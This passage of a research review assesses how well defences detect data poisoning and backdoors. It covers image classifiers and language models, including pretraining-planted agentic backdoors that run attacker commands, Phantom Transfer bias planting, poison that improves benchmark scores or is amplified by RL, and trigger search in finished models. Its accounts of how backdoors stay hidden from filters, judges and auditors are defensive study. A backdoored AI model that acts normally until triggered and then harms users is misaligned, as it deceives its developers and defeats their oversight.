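R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄))

where σ is the noise level, p is the model's confidence in the attacker's label, ζ is an upper limit on the image's score (in practice, the threshold), and p̄ is an upper limit on the chance that the image would get that label from noise without the trigger. Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve.

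The published proof supports a weaker claim. It shows that

score ≥ p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖/σ)

A larger trigger makes the right-hand side smaller, which allows a low score but doesn't guarantee one. So any trigger RPP catches must be at least as large as R, but RPP could still miss a trigger of that size.

RPP held up better than the other detectors on imbalanced data. Averaged over ten attacks, its true-positive rate fell from 95% on balanced data to 71% at an imbalance of 100 to 1 and 59% at 200 to 1. Confusion training's rate fell from 83% to 4% and then to zero, and activation clustering's fell from 66% to 15% and then to almost zero.

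These two detectors belong to different families but failed for related reasons. Activation clustering can't separate a handful of poisoned images from the thousands of others in a class. Confusion training is supposed to make the model stop classifying clean images correctly, but a model trained on such imbalanced data keeps predicting the large class, so its predictions still match the labels of the clean images in that class.

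The researchers created the imbalance by deleting images, so the tests also measure the effect of having less data. They ran the rival methods without adjusting them for imbalance. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photos, RPP caught 75–87% of the poisoned images across six attacks but also flagged 11–24% of the clean ones.

### Several attacks at once

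A large dataset may attract more than one attacker. In Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, the researchers put seven backdoors into CIFAR-10 and six into a collection of traffic-sign photos, each aimed at a different class. They tuned the defences on CIFAR-10 and used the same settings for the traffic signs. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks after filtering and retraining:

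| Defence | CIFAR-10, one attack at a time | CIFAR-10, seven at once | Traffic signs, one at a time | Traffic signs, six at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 81% | 74% | 89% |
| Neural Cleanse | 56% | 81% | 10% | 89% |
| Activation clustering | 66% | 83% | 60% | 89% |
| Spectral signatures | 22% | 46% | 51% | 81% |
| Anti-backdoor learning (adapted) | 81% | 64% | 45% | 86% |
| BaDLoss | 4% | 8% | 33% | 10% |

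Neural Cleanse's results changed the most. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class, and treats an unusually small change as a trigger. Alex and colleagues suggest that small changes stop being unusual when many classes are under attack. This explanation fits CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were targets, better than the traffic signs, where only six of 43 were. Like Neural Cleanse, SCR compares each class with the median, and its designers tested it only on attacks with a single target class.

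BaDLoss, Alex and colleagues' own method, records each example's loss over 30 passes through the data and compares the curve with those of 250 trusted examples. They found that the model learned some kinds of poison faster than clean images, as anti-backdoor learning assumes, but others more slowly, so BaDLoss looks for curves that are unusual in either direction.

It is an expensive filter, because it always discards 40% of the data. Poison made up about 8% of CIFAR-10, so even if BaDLoss found all of it, only a fifth of the discarded images would be poisoned, and the false-positive rate would be

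(40 − 8) / (100 − 8) ≈ 35%

Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell only from 91.8% to 88.4%, although it might fall more for unusual classes. The attacks also interacted. One that almost never worked alone on the traffic signs succeeded 93% of the time when combined with the others, so a developer can't assess a mixture of attacks by testing each one separately.

### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (2024) puts 20 attacks and 32 defences into one code base to reduce such differences in set-up. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses BackdoorBench's models to compare a new detector with seven of the strongest existing defences against seven attacks. The score, DER, combines the fall in an attack's success with any loss of accuracy. On the usual definition, a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

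Anti-backdoor learning scored from 0.12 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the best existing defence averaged 0.59. The new detector scored 0.63 when it checked inputs as they arrived and 0.70 when it worked offline. These figures are somewhat optimistic for the methods that check inputs, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best scores. A developer who doesn't know which inputs carry a trigger couldn't do that.

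### Family, clean data and attack

The next table groups the detectors by family, which is again an interpretation. Each entry gives the average true-positive rate, then the average false-positive rate, on CIFAR-10. The first column of results comes from Yang and colleagues, and the others are simple averages of published results. Methods that perturb an image or a network and observe the response count as harm-signal detectors here, although a stable output is only indirect evidence of harm.

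| Family | Detector | Yang and colleagues, 12 attacks | *RPP*, 10 attacks, balanced | *RPP*, 10 attacks, 100 to 1 | Han and colleagues, 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Spectral signatures | – | 65% / 8% | 24% / 8% | – |
| Anomaly | Activation clustering | – | 66% / 11% | 15% / 2% | – |
| Anomaly | TED | – | 91% / 10% | 60% / 19% | – |
| Anomaly | SCAn | 40% / 0% | – | – | – |
| Anomaly | FLARE | 41% / 10% | – | – | – |
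| Anomaly | Beatrix | 81% / 4% | – | – | – |
| Anomaly | SPECTRE (with help) | 86% / 3% | – | – | – |
| Anomaly | SCR | 99.7% / 2% | – | – | – |
| Anomaly | Deep k-NN | – | – | – | 18% / 0.4% |
| Harm-signal | Confusion training | 80% / 3% | 83% / 10% | 4% / 6% | – |
| Harm-signal | ASSET | – | 82% / 14% | 8% / 6% | – |
| Harm-signal | PSBD | 74% / 20% | – | – | – |
| Harm-signal | STRIP | – | 57% / 17% | 24% / 21% | – |
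| Harm-signal | SCALE-UP | – | 79% / 21% | 53% / 29% | – |
| Harm-signal | IBD-PSC | – | 91% / 10% | 63% / 19% | – |
| Harm-signal | RPP | – | 95% / 9% | 71% / 13% | – |
| Neither | Anti-backdoor learning | – | 61% / 5% | 1% / 1% | – |
| Neither | AGPD | 71% / 4% | – | – | – |
| Neither | SAM-Beatrix | 83% / 5% | – | – | – |
| Neither | EPIC | – | – | – | 61% / 25% |
| Neither | SAGE | – | – | – | 99% / 0.7% |

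A detector's family is a poor predictor of its performance. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the anomaly detectors ranged from 40% to 99.7%, and both harm-signal detectors fell within that range. In the *RPP* comparison, TED and IBD-PSC, which come from different families, have almost identical averages on balanced data.

The attack matters much more. On the same CIFAR-10 images, FLARE found at least 88% of the poison in five attacks and at most 7% in the other seven. PSBD, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how the predictions shift, found at least 90% in nine attacks and at most 14% in the other three, which were all clean-label attacks. Deep k-NN, which flags images whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours, found an average of only 18% of the poison in Han and colleagues' tests. In *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for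 Backdoor Defense* (2025), where backdoor poison made up 5–15% of the data, deep k-NN typically found about 75–80% of it, and almost every image it flagged was poisoned.

Clean data helps, but how a detector uses it can matter as much as the amount. When Yang and colleagues made SCR subtract the single nearest trusted image instead of the best mixture of trusted images, still with 30 images per class, its true-positive rate fell from 99.7% to 18% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two image sets. Thirty images per class can also be a large requirement, since it means 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, or 6% of its training set.

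### How far the benchmarks are from real datasets

SCR, SAGE, RPP and BaDLoss each did best overall in the paper that introduced them. This is unsurprising, because researchers know how to tune their own method and rarely publish one that does worse than existing detectors.

Abad and colleagues ran 16 existing defences in more than 3,000 experiments. Many worked on small images but failed on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photos, because they either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. Only Meta-Sift, which selects a subset of the data that is likely to be clean, avoided both problems. In Han and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift found at most 21% of the poison, but they used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images rather than to select a clean subset. More than 73% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST,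 a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K.

Only about 58% of the defences had been tested against an adaptive attack. Han and colleagues ran none against SAGE, though they point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike. RPP was tested against two, including one in which the attacker used a fainter trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate. RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned images on balanced data but only 46.5% at an imbalance of 200 to 1.

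The benchmarks also use unrealistic amounts of poison. Abad and colleagues found that the most common shares were 1% and 5% of the training data. By contrast, Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains. At SCR's average true and false positive rates on CIFAR-10, about a third of the flagged images would be poisoned if poison made up 1% of the data, but only about one in 200 would be if it made up 0.01%.

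## Tests on language models

Language models train on so much text that few attackers could supply even a thousandth of it. A detector may therefore have to find poisoned examples that are much rarer than those in most image benchmarks.

### How little poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, gave the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

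They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th word (or piece of a word) before seeing it. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

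With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack always failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in smaller experiments, including one in which the trigger switched a model from English to German. When the researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similarly small numbers. Poisoning about 90 of a model's 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) was enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time.

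Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they didn't test any filters. Their poisoned documents contained gibberish, so a filter for high perplexity would probably have caught many of them.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. This advantage depends on whether the inspection works.

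### A backdoor that survives clean training

Developers usually pretrain a language model on web text, then fine-tune it on example conversations and train it on people's preferences between answers. They often add reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score. Outsiders can reach pretraining more easily than the later stages.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025) reports that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text was enough for three of four kinds of attack to persist after fine-tuning and preference training. A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish persisted when 0.001% of the text was poisoned.

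Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) then tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text and keeping all later training stages clean. The backdoor made a model issue a command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine.

They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the model would read it. The other was a kind of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request. The table gives the results for the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs:

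| Trigger | Prompts with at least one success in 32 samples | Success rate per sample |
|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which the model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 runs. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a model in use would receive the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single try, the backdoor worked about half the time.

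The two columns also show that some prompts set off the backdoor much more readily than others. If every prompt containing the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per sample, the share with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

rather than 10.5%. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in relatively few prompts or training runs. A developer who somehow guessed the rare string and tried it on a few requests could easily see nothing wrong.

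Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of 300 ordinary requests, at every size and after every later stage of training. On trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts, the rate was at most 0.06%. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and a clean model averaged 58.3%. The silent-backdoor objection therefore applies fully to a developer who waits for misbehaviour on ordinary requests.

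Testing straight after pretraining wouldn't have helped much either. At that stage, the file path triggered the backdoor on 30% of prompts on average, and the rare string on 0.4%. Clean fine-tuning raised these figures to 92% and 13%, because it taught the model the conversation format in which the backdoor could operate. Preference training then changed them very little. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, so developers can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor or that it will leave one intact.

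This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor did. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, in a single training run, the rare string worked at least once in 32 samples on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contained about as much text in total as Souly and colleagues' 250. Their result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor an attacker might want.

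Hu and colleagues argue that their poison would leave little for a filter to detect, though they didn't run a filter on it. The poison stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, which worked much better than imitating conversations. Imitated conversations would also have been more conspicuous.

### Filtering out surprising text

The simplest anomaly detector for text removes passages with high perplexity. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested such a detector on poison hidden in datasets that developers might use to improve a model's benchmark scores. The datasets consisted of exam questions, tweets labelled by sentiment, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. The poison made up 2–10% of each dataset.

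The filter used GPT-2, an older language model, to score how surprising each input was, and flagged the inputs with the highest scores. The researchers allowed a false-positive rate of up to 5%.

| Dataset | Median perplexity of clean inputs | Median perplexity of poisoned inputs | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Harmless requests | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

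Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught more poisoned ones. In all three datasets, the poisoned inputs were typically less surprising than the clean ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried a filter based on loss, which flags the examples whose labels or answers a model fits worst. They first trained the model for two passes through the poisoned data. This filter did badly for the same reason, since the model fitted the poison better than the clean data.

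They suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help, though they didn't test it. Their figures give some idea of how well it could work. They report a number called the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A useless score gives 0.5. Reversing the filter turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A:

| Dataset | Perplexity | Perplexity, reversed | Loss | Loss, reversed |
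|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.029 | 0.971 |
| Tweets | 0.098 | 0.902 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Harmless requests | 0.084 | 0.916 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Reversing the perplexity filter would barely help with the exam questions. It looks much better on the other two datasets, but probably for a reason that wouldn't carry over to other attacks. In those datasets, the triggers were topics, such as artificial intelligence, and the poison came from existing texts about them. Tweets about AI may be more predictable to GPT-2 than the average tweet, in which case the reversed filter would also remove clean tweets about AI. It would also remove the most fluent text in any dataset and keep the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used.

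The reversed loss filter is more promising. In two of the three datasets, practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so a threshold could separate them almost completely. Anti-backdoor learning already uses this idea when it isolates the images a model fits best. The filter shares that method's weaknesses. The developer has to choose the threshold without knowing which examples are poisoned, and Alex and colleagues found that models learn some kinds of image poison more slowly than clean data. Also, nobody designed the poison in this test to evade a reversed filter.

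An attack may make text either more or less surprising than usual, so a developer could filter out both the most and the least surprising text. To keep the total number of false positives the same, each threshold would have to be more extreme, and each filter would catch less poisoned text than it would if used alone.

### Rewriting the text

Some developers have another model rephrase their training data, which might destroy a trigger without anyone having to find it. Rephrasing doesn't detect poisoned data, so it belongs to neither family.

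Wu and colleagues had three models rewrite poisoned exam questions. The rewriting removed all the rare strings and almost all the invisible characters used as triggers, but triggers that were part of the topic or the answer format nearly always survived. Models trained on the rewritten questions still responded to the surviving triggers more than 99% of the time. Removing rewritten questions that closely resembled the originals made almost no difference.

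### Filters that read the content

A developer can also use a language model to check whether each example looks suspicious. The model can detect things that word statistics miss, but only if it can recognise them in the text.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a problem for this approach. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding. A model with a certain trait produces data unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that data acquires the trait. For instance, a model could acquire a liking for owls from strings of random numbers. The effect almost vanished when the two models came from different families, so it was of limited use to an attacker.

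In Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues created short answers to everyday questions that looked harmless but made other models trained on them favour a chosen target. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The effect can pass between models from different developers, as data from one of Google's Gemma models changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The researchers tried two main filters. One looked for words that were more frequent than in a reference dataset, and the other was a model judge. Each had a basic version, which didn't know what the attack was, and an informed version. The informed judge received a full description of the attack and its target, while the informed word filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset. They first checked the filters on attacks from earlier research:

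| Data | Version of the filter | Flagged by word frequency | Flagged by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an invented trigger word | Basic | 100% | 100% |
| Data that gives a model a Hitler persona | Informed | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor based on Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Basic | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Informed | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
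| Clean data | Basic | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The filters flagged about as much of the Phantom Transfer data as of clean data, or less. This is a severe failure, since the judge had been told exactly what to look for, but the attack was adaptive. The researchers had already screened the poison with the same model that later served as the judge, which removed most of what it could detect. A different judge might have found more. The researchers also didn't formally test whether human readers could spot the poison.

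Removing a few per cent of the examples did little to the attack. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, named the target when someone asked for its favourite leader, religion and so on:

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% removed at random | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Informed model judge | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
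| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |
| Every answer rephrased | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |

Each percentage comes from about 50 questions, so a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance. Rephrasing and the classifier had the largest effects overall, but neither lowered the figure for the United Kingdom.

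The tests were unfair to the three detectors from the image experiments. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all treat most of the data as normal, but these datasets were entirely poisoned. The detectors also used representations from a separate, general-purpose text model. Tran and colleagues had found that spectral signatures depend on training to amplify the trigger, which can't happen in a model that has never trained on the poison.

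The researchers trained the classifier on examples of the poison to sort text into five groups: clean data and the four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, which makes it nearly useless for judging a single example but potentially useful for judging a whole dataset. Suppose it puts 20% of clean examples and 30% of pro-Catholic ones in the "Catholicism" group. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, that group would contain about 2,000 if the data are clean and 3,000 if they are poisoned. Chance would normally shift the count by fewer than 100, so the poisoned dataset would look clearly abnormal. A real developer would have to know the target in advance to train such a classifier, but Draganov and colleagues sensibly recommend checking whole datasets as well as recording where data come from.

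Phantom Transfer also needs much more poison than the gibberish backdoor. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker would need to supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, which is plausible for a hostile contractor but not for someone who edits a few web pages.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the planted behaviour never appears in the training data, so a judge has even less evidence to examine. The paper proposes using the attack to protect datasets, because an owner could later check whether a model had trained on theirs.

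### Poison that improves the score

Testing what the data does to a model, rather than what the text looks like, can also fail. The most obvious test is whether the data improves benchmark performance, and all of Wu and colleagues' poisoned datasets would have passed it, because they were designed to. In all 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario that they tested, the model's score rose, by between 2 and 53 percentage points, and the backdoor worked on 82–100% of triggered inputs.

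Some of the largest gains came when the developer trained on the benchmark's own test questions or the attacker controlled both the training and test data. The gains were smaller, at 2–37 points, when the benchmark was clean. Even so, RONI, which rejects data that lower accuracy, offers no protection against someone who mixes a little poison into otherwise useful data.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor for a similar reason. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning of models that use tools, to make them sometimes consult an outside source the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Because the source gave correct answers, models that consulted it earned higher scores during clean reinforcement learning. This training raised the attack's success rate to 40–98% on the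 kinds of task used in training and 13–30% on others.

A check between the two stages would have found almost no harm, and the scores during the second stage would have looked like progress. Ordinary safety filters didn't flag the behaviour. Language models acting as auditors had a precision of 4.5%, so about 21 of every 22 alarms were false.

### Poison that does little on its own

A developer might train a small model on each new batch of data and reject any batch that makes the model misbehave. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where this test would pass a harmful batch.

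In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all paired with an unusual instruction. When given that instruction afterwards, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to a model without the training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples with a normal instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate under the unusual instruction rose to 16%. The rate under the normal instruction didn't change, so the clean data had helped to create a backdoor.

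Their explanation is a simple regression model. Suppose that how strongly the model shows a trait is

trait = a × task + b × trigger

where "task" and "trigger" are 1 if present and 0 if not. In the poisoned data, the task, the trigger and the trait always occur together:

| Data | Task | Trigger | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The poisoned row only requires that a + b = 1, where a is the task's contribution to the trait and b is the trigger's. Training may settle on a = 1 and b = 0, in which case the trait depends only on the task and the trigger does nothing elsewhere. Adding the clean row requires a = 0, which leaves b = 1, so the trigger produces the trait on any task.

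The experiments used small models and datasets that the researchers had built for the purpose, and a rise from 7% to 16% is modest. But they weaken the case for any detector that tests data in isolation, whether it measures harm or has a judge read the text. A developer would have to test each batch together with the data it will be added to, and test it again if those data change.

### Predicting a change of character

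Harm-signal detectors can also try to predict how data will change a model before anyone trains the model on it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked for directions in a model's internal representations that correspond to character traits, such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. To find each direction, they compared the model's representations when it showed the trait with those when it didn't.

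They then predict how strongly a dataset will push the model along that direction v:

predicted shift = average over examples of (h_data − h_own) · v

Here h_data is the internal representation of the answer in the training data, and h_own is the representation of the answer the model would have given by itself. With made-up numbers, if h_data = (3, 1), h_own = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0), the example contributes a shift of 2. If h_data were (1, 4), it would be further from h_own but contribute nothing, because it differs in a direction unrelated to the trait. An anomaly detector that measured plain distance would rate the second example as more suspicious.

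The researchers found that predictions made with persona vectors could identify both datasets and single examples that would produce an unwanted change. Persona vectors are therefore one of the clearest harm-signal detectors for text, since they can be used to estimate a specific bad effect and identify the examples responsible. The method still defines harm relative to a norm, which is the model's usual answers.

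Persona vectors also require the developer to name the trait beforehand, and few developers would think to check for an unusual fondness for the United Kingdom. Phantom Transfer may also be difficult to detect this way because a single direction may not capture everything that the poisoned text passes on. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack by pushing a model along a direction for the target sentiment while it wrote the training data. The resulting text expressed the sentiment openly, yet in most settings it changed other models less than the original poison did. They call this result confusing. The experiment didn't test persona vectors as a filter, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

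### Side effects in the finished model

If the training data are missing, a developer can only examine the model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The inspector has the model's parameters and knows what kind of misbehaviour to worry about. Without the training data, ToxScreen can't show which examples are poisoned, and its true-positive rates would be for detecting backdoored models or triggers rather than poisoned data.

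Most backdoors had little effect on general ability, and average performance across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of normal. However, some backdoors changed scores by up to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests lowered the score, while those that made it negative about a topic or person raised it.

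This is a harm signal that appears without the trigger, which Hu and colleagues' models lacked. Its use is limited, however, because the researchers measured each change against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which their imagined inspector doesn't have. A developer who still has the data could make the comparison by training with and without a suspicious batch, though most people would hardly see a rise in a truthfulness score as a sign of danger. Most of the ToxScreen models also trained on data that was 10% poison, a hundred times the share in Hu and colleagues' main experiments. Hu and colleagues didn't report TruthfulQA scores, so it isn't known whether their much rarer poison would have changed them.

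Safety tests gave a second signal, because some models with a backdoor designed to suppress refusals had become easier to misuse even without the trigger. One 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. A developer would have good reason not to release that model, whatever had caused the problem.

The researchers also searched for the triggers. They added each of about 24,000 random candidates to a set of test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers had put the planted trigger in the list, the test shows that the method can recognise a trigger, but not that it can find one unaided. In one especially vulnerable model, 97% of the random candidates produced the behaviour, so ranking first was not evidence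 that a candidate was the planted trigger. Three methods that used the model's gradients to build candidates step by step never recovered a planted trigger.

To separate real triggers from strings that merely confuse a model, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input interacts with the parameters involved in the behaviour, such as refusing. For a candidate c, they calculated

ρ(c) = interaction with c / interaction without c

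Planted triggers tended to reduce the interaction, and keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the false positives. The method works on single words and short phrases, so it cannot detect a backdoor triggered by a subject, as in the models that criticised a particular person whenever he came up in conversation.

Questioning a model directly can reveal a change that is always present. After Draganov and colleagues planted a constant pro-Reagan bias in a model, a model judge flagged 100% of the direct interviews as suspicious, compared with 30% for a clean model. An automated auditing tool called Petri barely distinguished the two models. When they instead planted a pro-Catholic bias that depended on mentions of Reagan, direct questioning also became much less reliable.

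## Records from systems in use: how poisoning was found and what false alarms cost

In a laboratory, researchers know which examples they poisoned, so they can count the ones a detector missed. Operators of working systems don't know which examples are poisoned, so public records cover only the attacks that somebody noticed and are unlikely to include a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Attacks that people noticed

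Spammers regularly try to retrain Gmail's spam filter, which learns from users who mark messages as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes organised groups that reported masses of spam as legitimate mail, with at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. He calls this model skewing and considers it the most common kind of poisoning in practice. The campaigns were probably detected because the data looked odd, specifically in the number of reports rather than in any one message.

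Securelist, a site run by the antivirus company Kaspersky, recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying most of the training sample. This forces spammers to take extra steps. The restriction fits neither family of detector, since nobody has to judge whether a message is odd or harmful.

Antivirus companies learn from files that people upload to shared collections. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Someone had uploaded many variants of the same program within a short time. The variants were near-copies with identical creation times, and some didn't run, but classifiers still assigned them to the ransomware family.

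According to a 2015 Reuters report, complaints from Microsoft's customers exposed a third attack in 2013. The company's antivirus program was blocking harmless printer software. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the printer file, and Microsoft had classified the copy as malware. The program then also blocked the original because the two files were so alike. Microsoft's researchers later found thousands of other harmless files that someone had altered to look malicious. Who was responsible remains disputed.

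Microsoft's chatbot Tay made offensive statements on Twitter, so people could see what had happened without a detector. The company took it offline within a day of its launch in 2016.

Two of these attacks were probably found because the data looked odd and the other two because they did harm. None seems to have been found by chance. Four cases are too few to rank the two approaches, especially as all four attacks were easy to notice. Each involved either many similar inputs or misbehaviour that ordinary users could see, and none was a backdoor.

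### Demonstrations, and other things called poisoning

Several reports about poisoned or backdoored AI systems appeared in November 2026, and they describe quite different things.

One was a real attack on software. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents contained a program that stole login credentials when Python started. "Poisoned" here means that the package contained malicious code. No model had learned from bad data, so none of the detectors in the earlier experiments would apply.

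Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes another case, a demonstration in which researchers planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. The technique, called Lazarus, needs access to the model's stored parameters but no training data. In one example, a change of date could make an agent download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

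Advanced AI agents could spot the edits when the researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection required comparing the parameters with the originals. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many parameters, while planting neurons tends to make large changes in a few places. This is anomaly detection under nearly ideal conditions, and like Forrest and colleagues' file protection, it starts from an original copy.

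*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. This is a claim about what attackers can do, so it should not be counted as a record of an actual attack. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining text should not be counted either, because it existed only in models they had trained for the experiment.

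People also use "poisoning" for attacks on an assistant's memory. Microsoft describes attackers who insert instructions or false facts into the notes an assistant keeps about its user to influence later conversations. These attacks don't change the training data or parameters, and deleting the notes should remove the problem.

In models that developers share, Microsoft distinguishes malicious code hidden in the model's files, which a malware scanner may find, from a backdoor the model has learned. The backdoor contains no malicious code to scan for, only parameters that produce bad behaviour when the trigger appears.

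### Why most alarms are false

A developer who runs a detector on real data has to do something about its alarms, and when poison is rare, nearly all of them will be false. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for computer networks. He imagined a small office whose computers produce 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Suppose a detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other events. It then raises about 100 false alarms a day, so the share of alarms that are real is

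2 / (2 + 100) ≈ 2%

The detector is right about 99.9% of harmless events, yet the office can expect 98 of every 100 alarms to be false. People tend to find this surprising because they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are. That mistake is the base-rate fallacy. In general, if a share b of the items is bad,

precision = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

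Now take a training set of 100 million documents. Suppose that 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' tests, and that a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250 | 99,999,750 |
| Flagged | 225 | about 100,000 |

The precision is 225 / 100,225, or about 0.2%, which means one in every 445 flagged documents is poisoned. Checking every flagged document at one a minute would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year.

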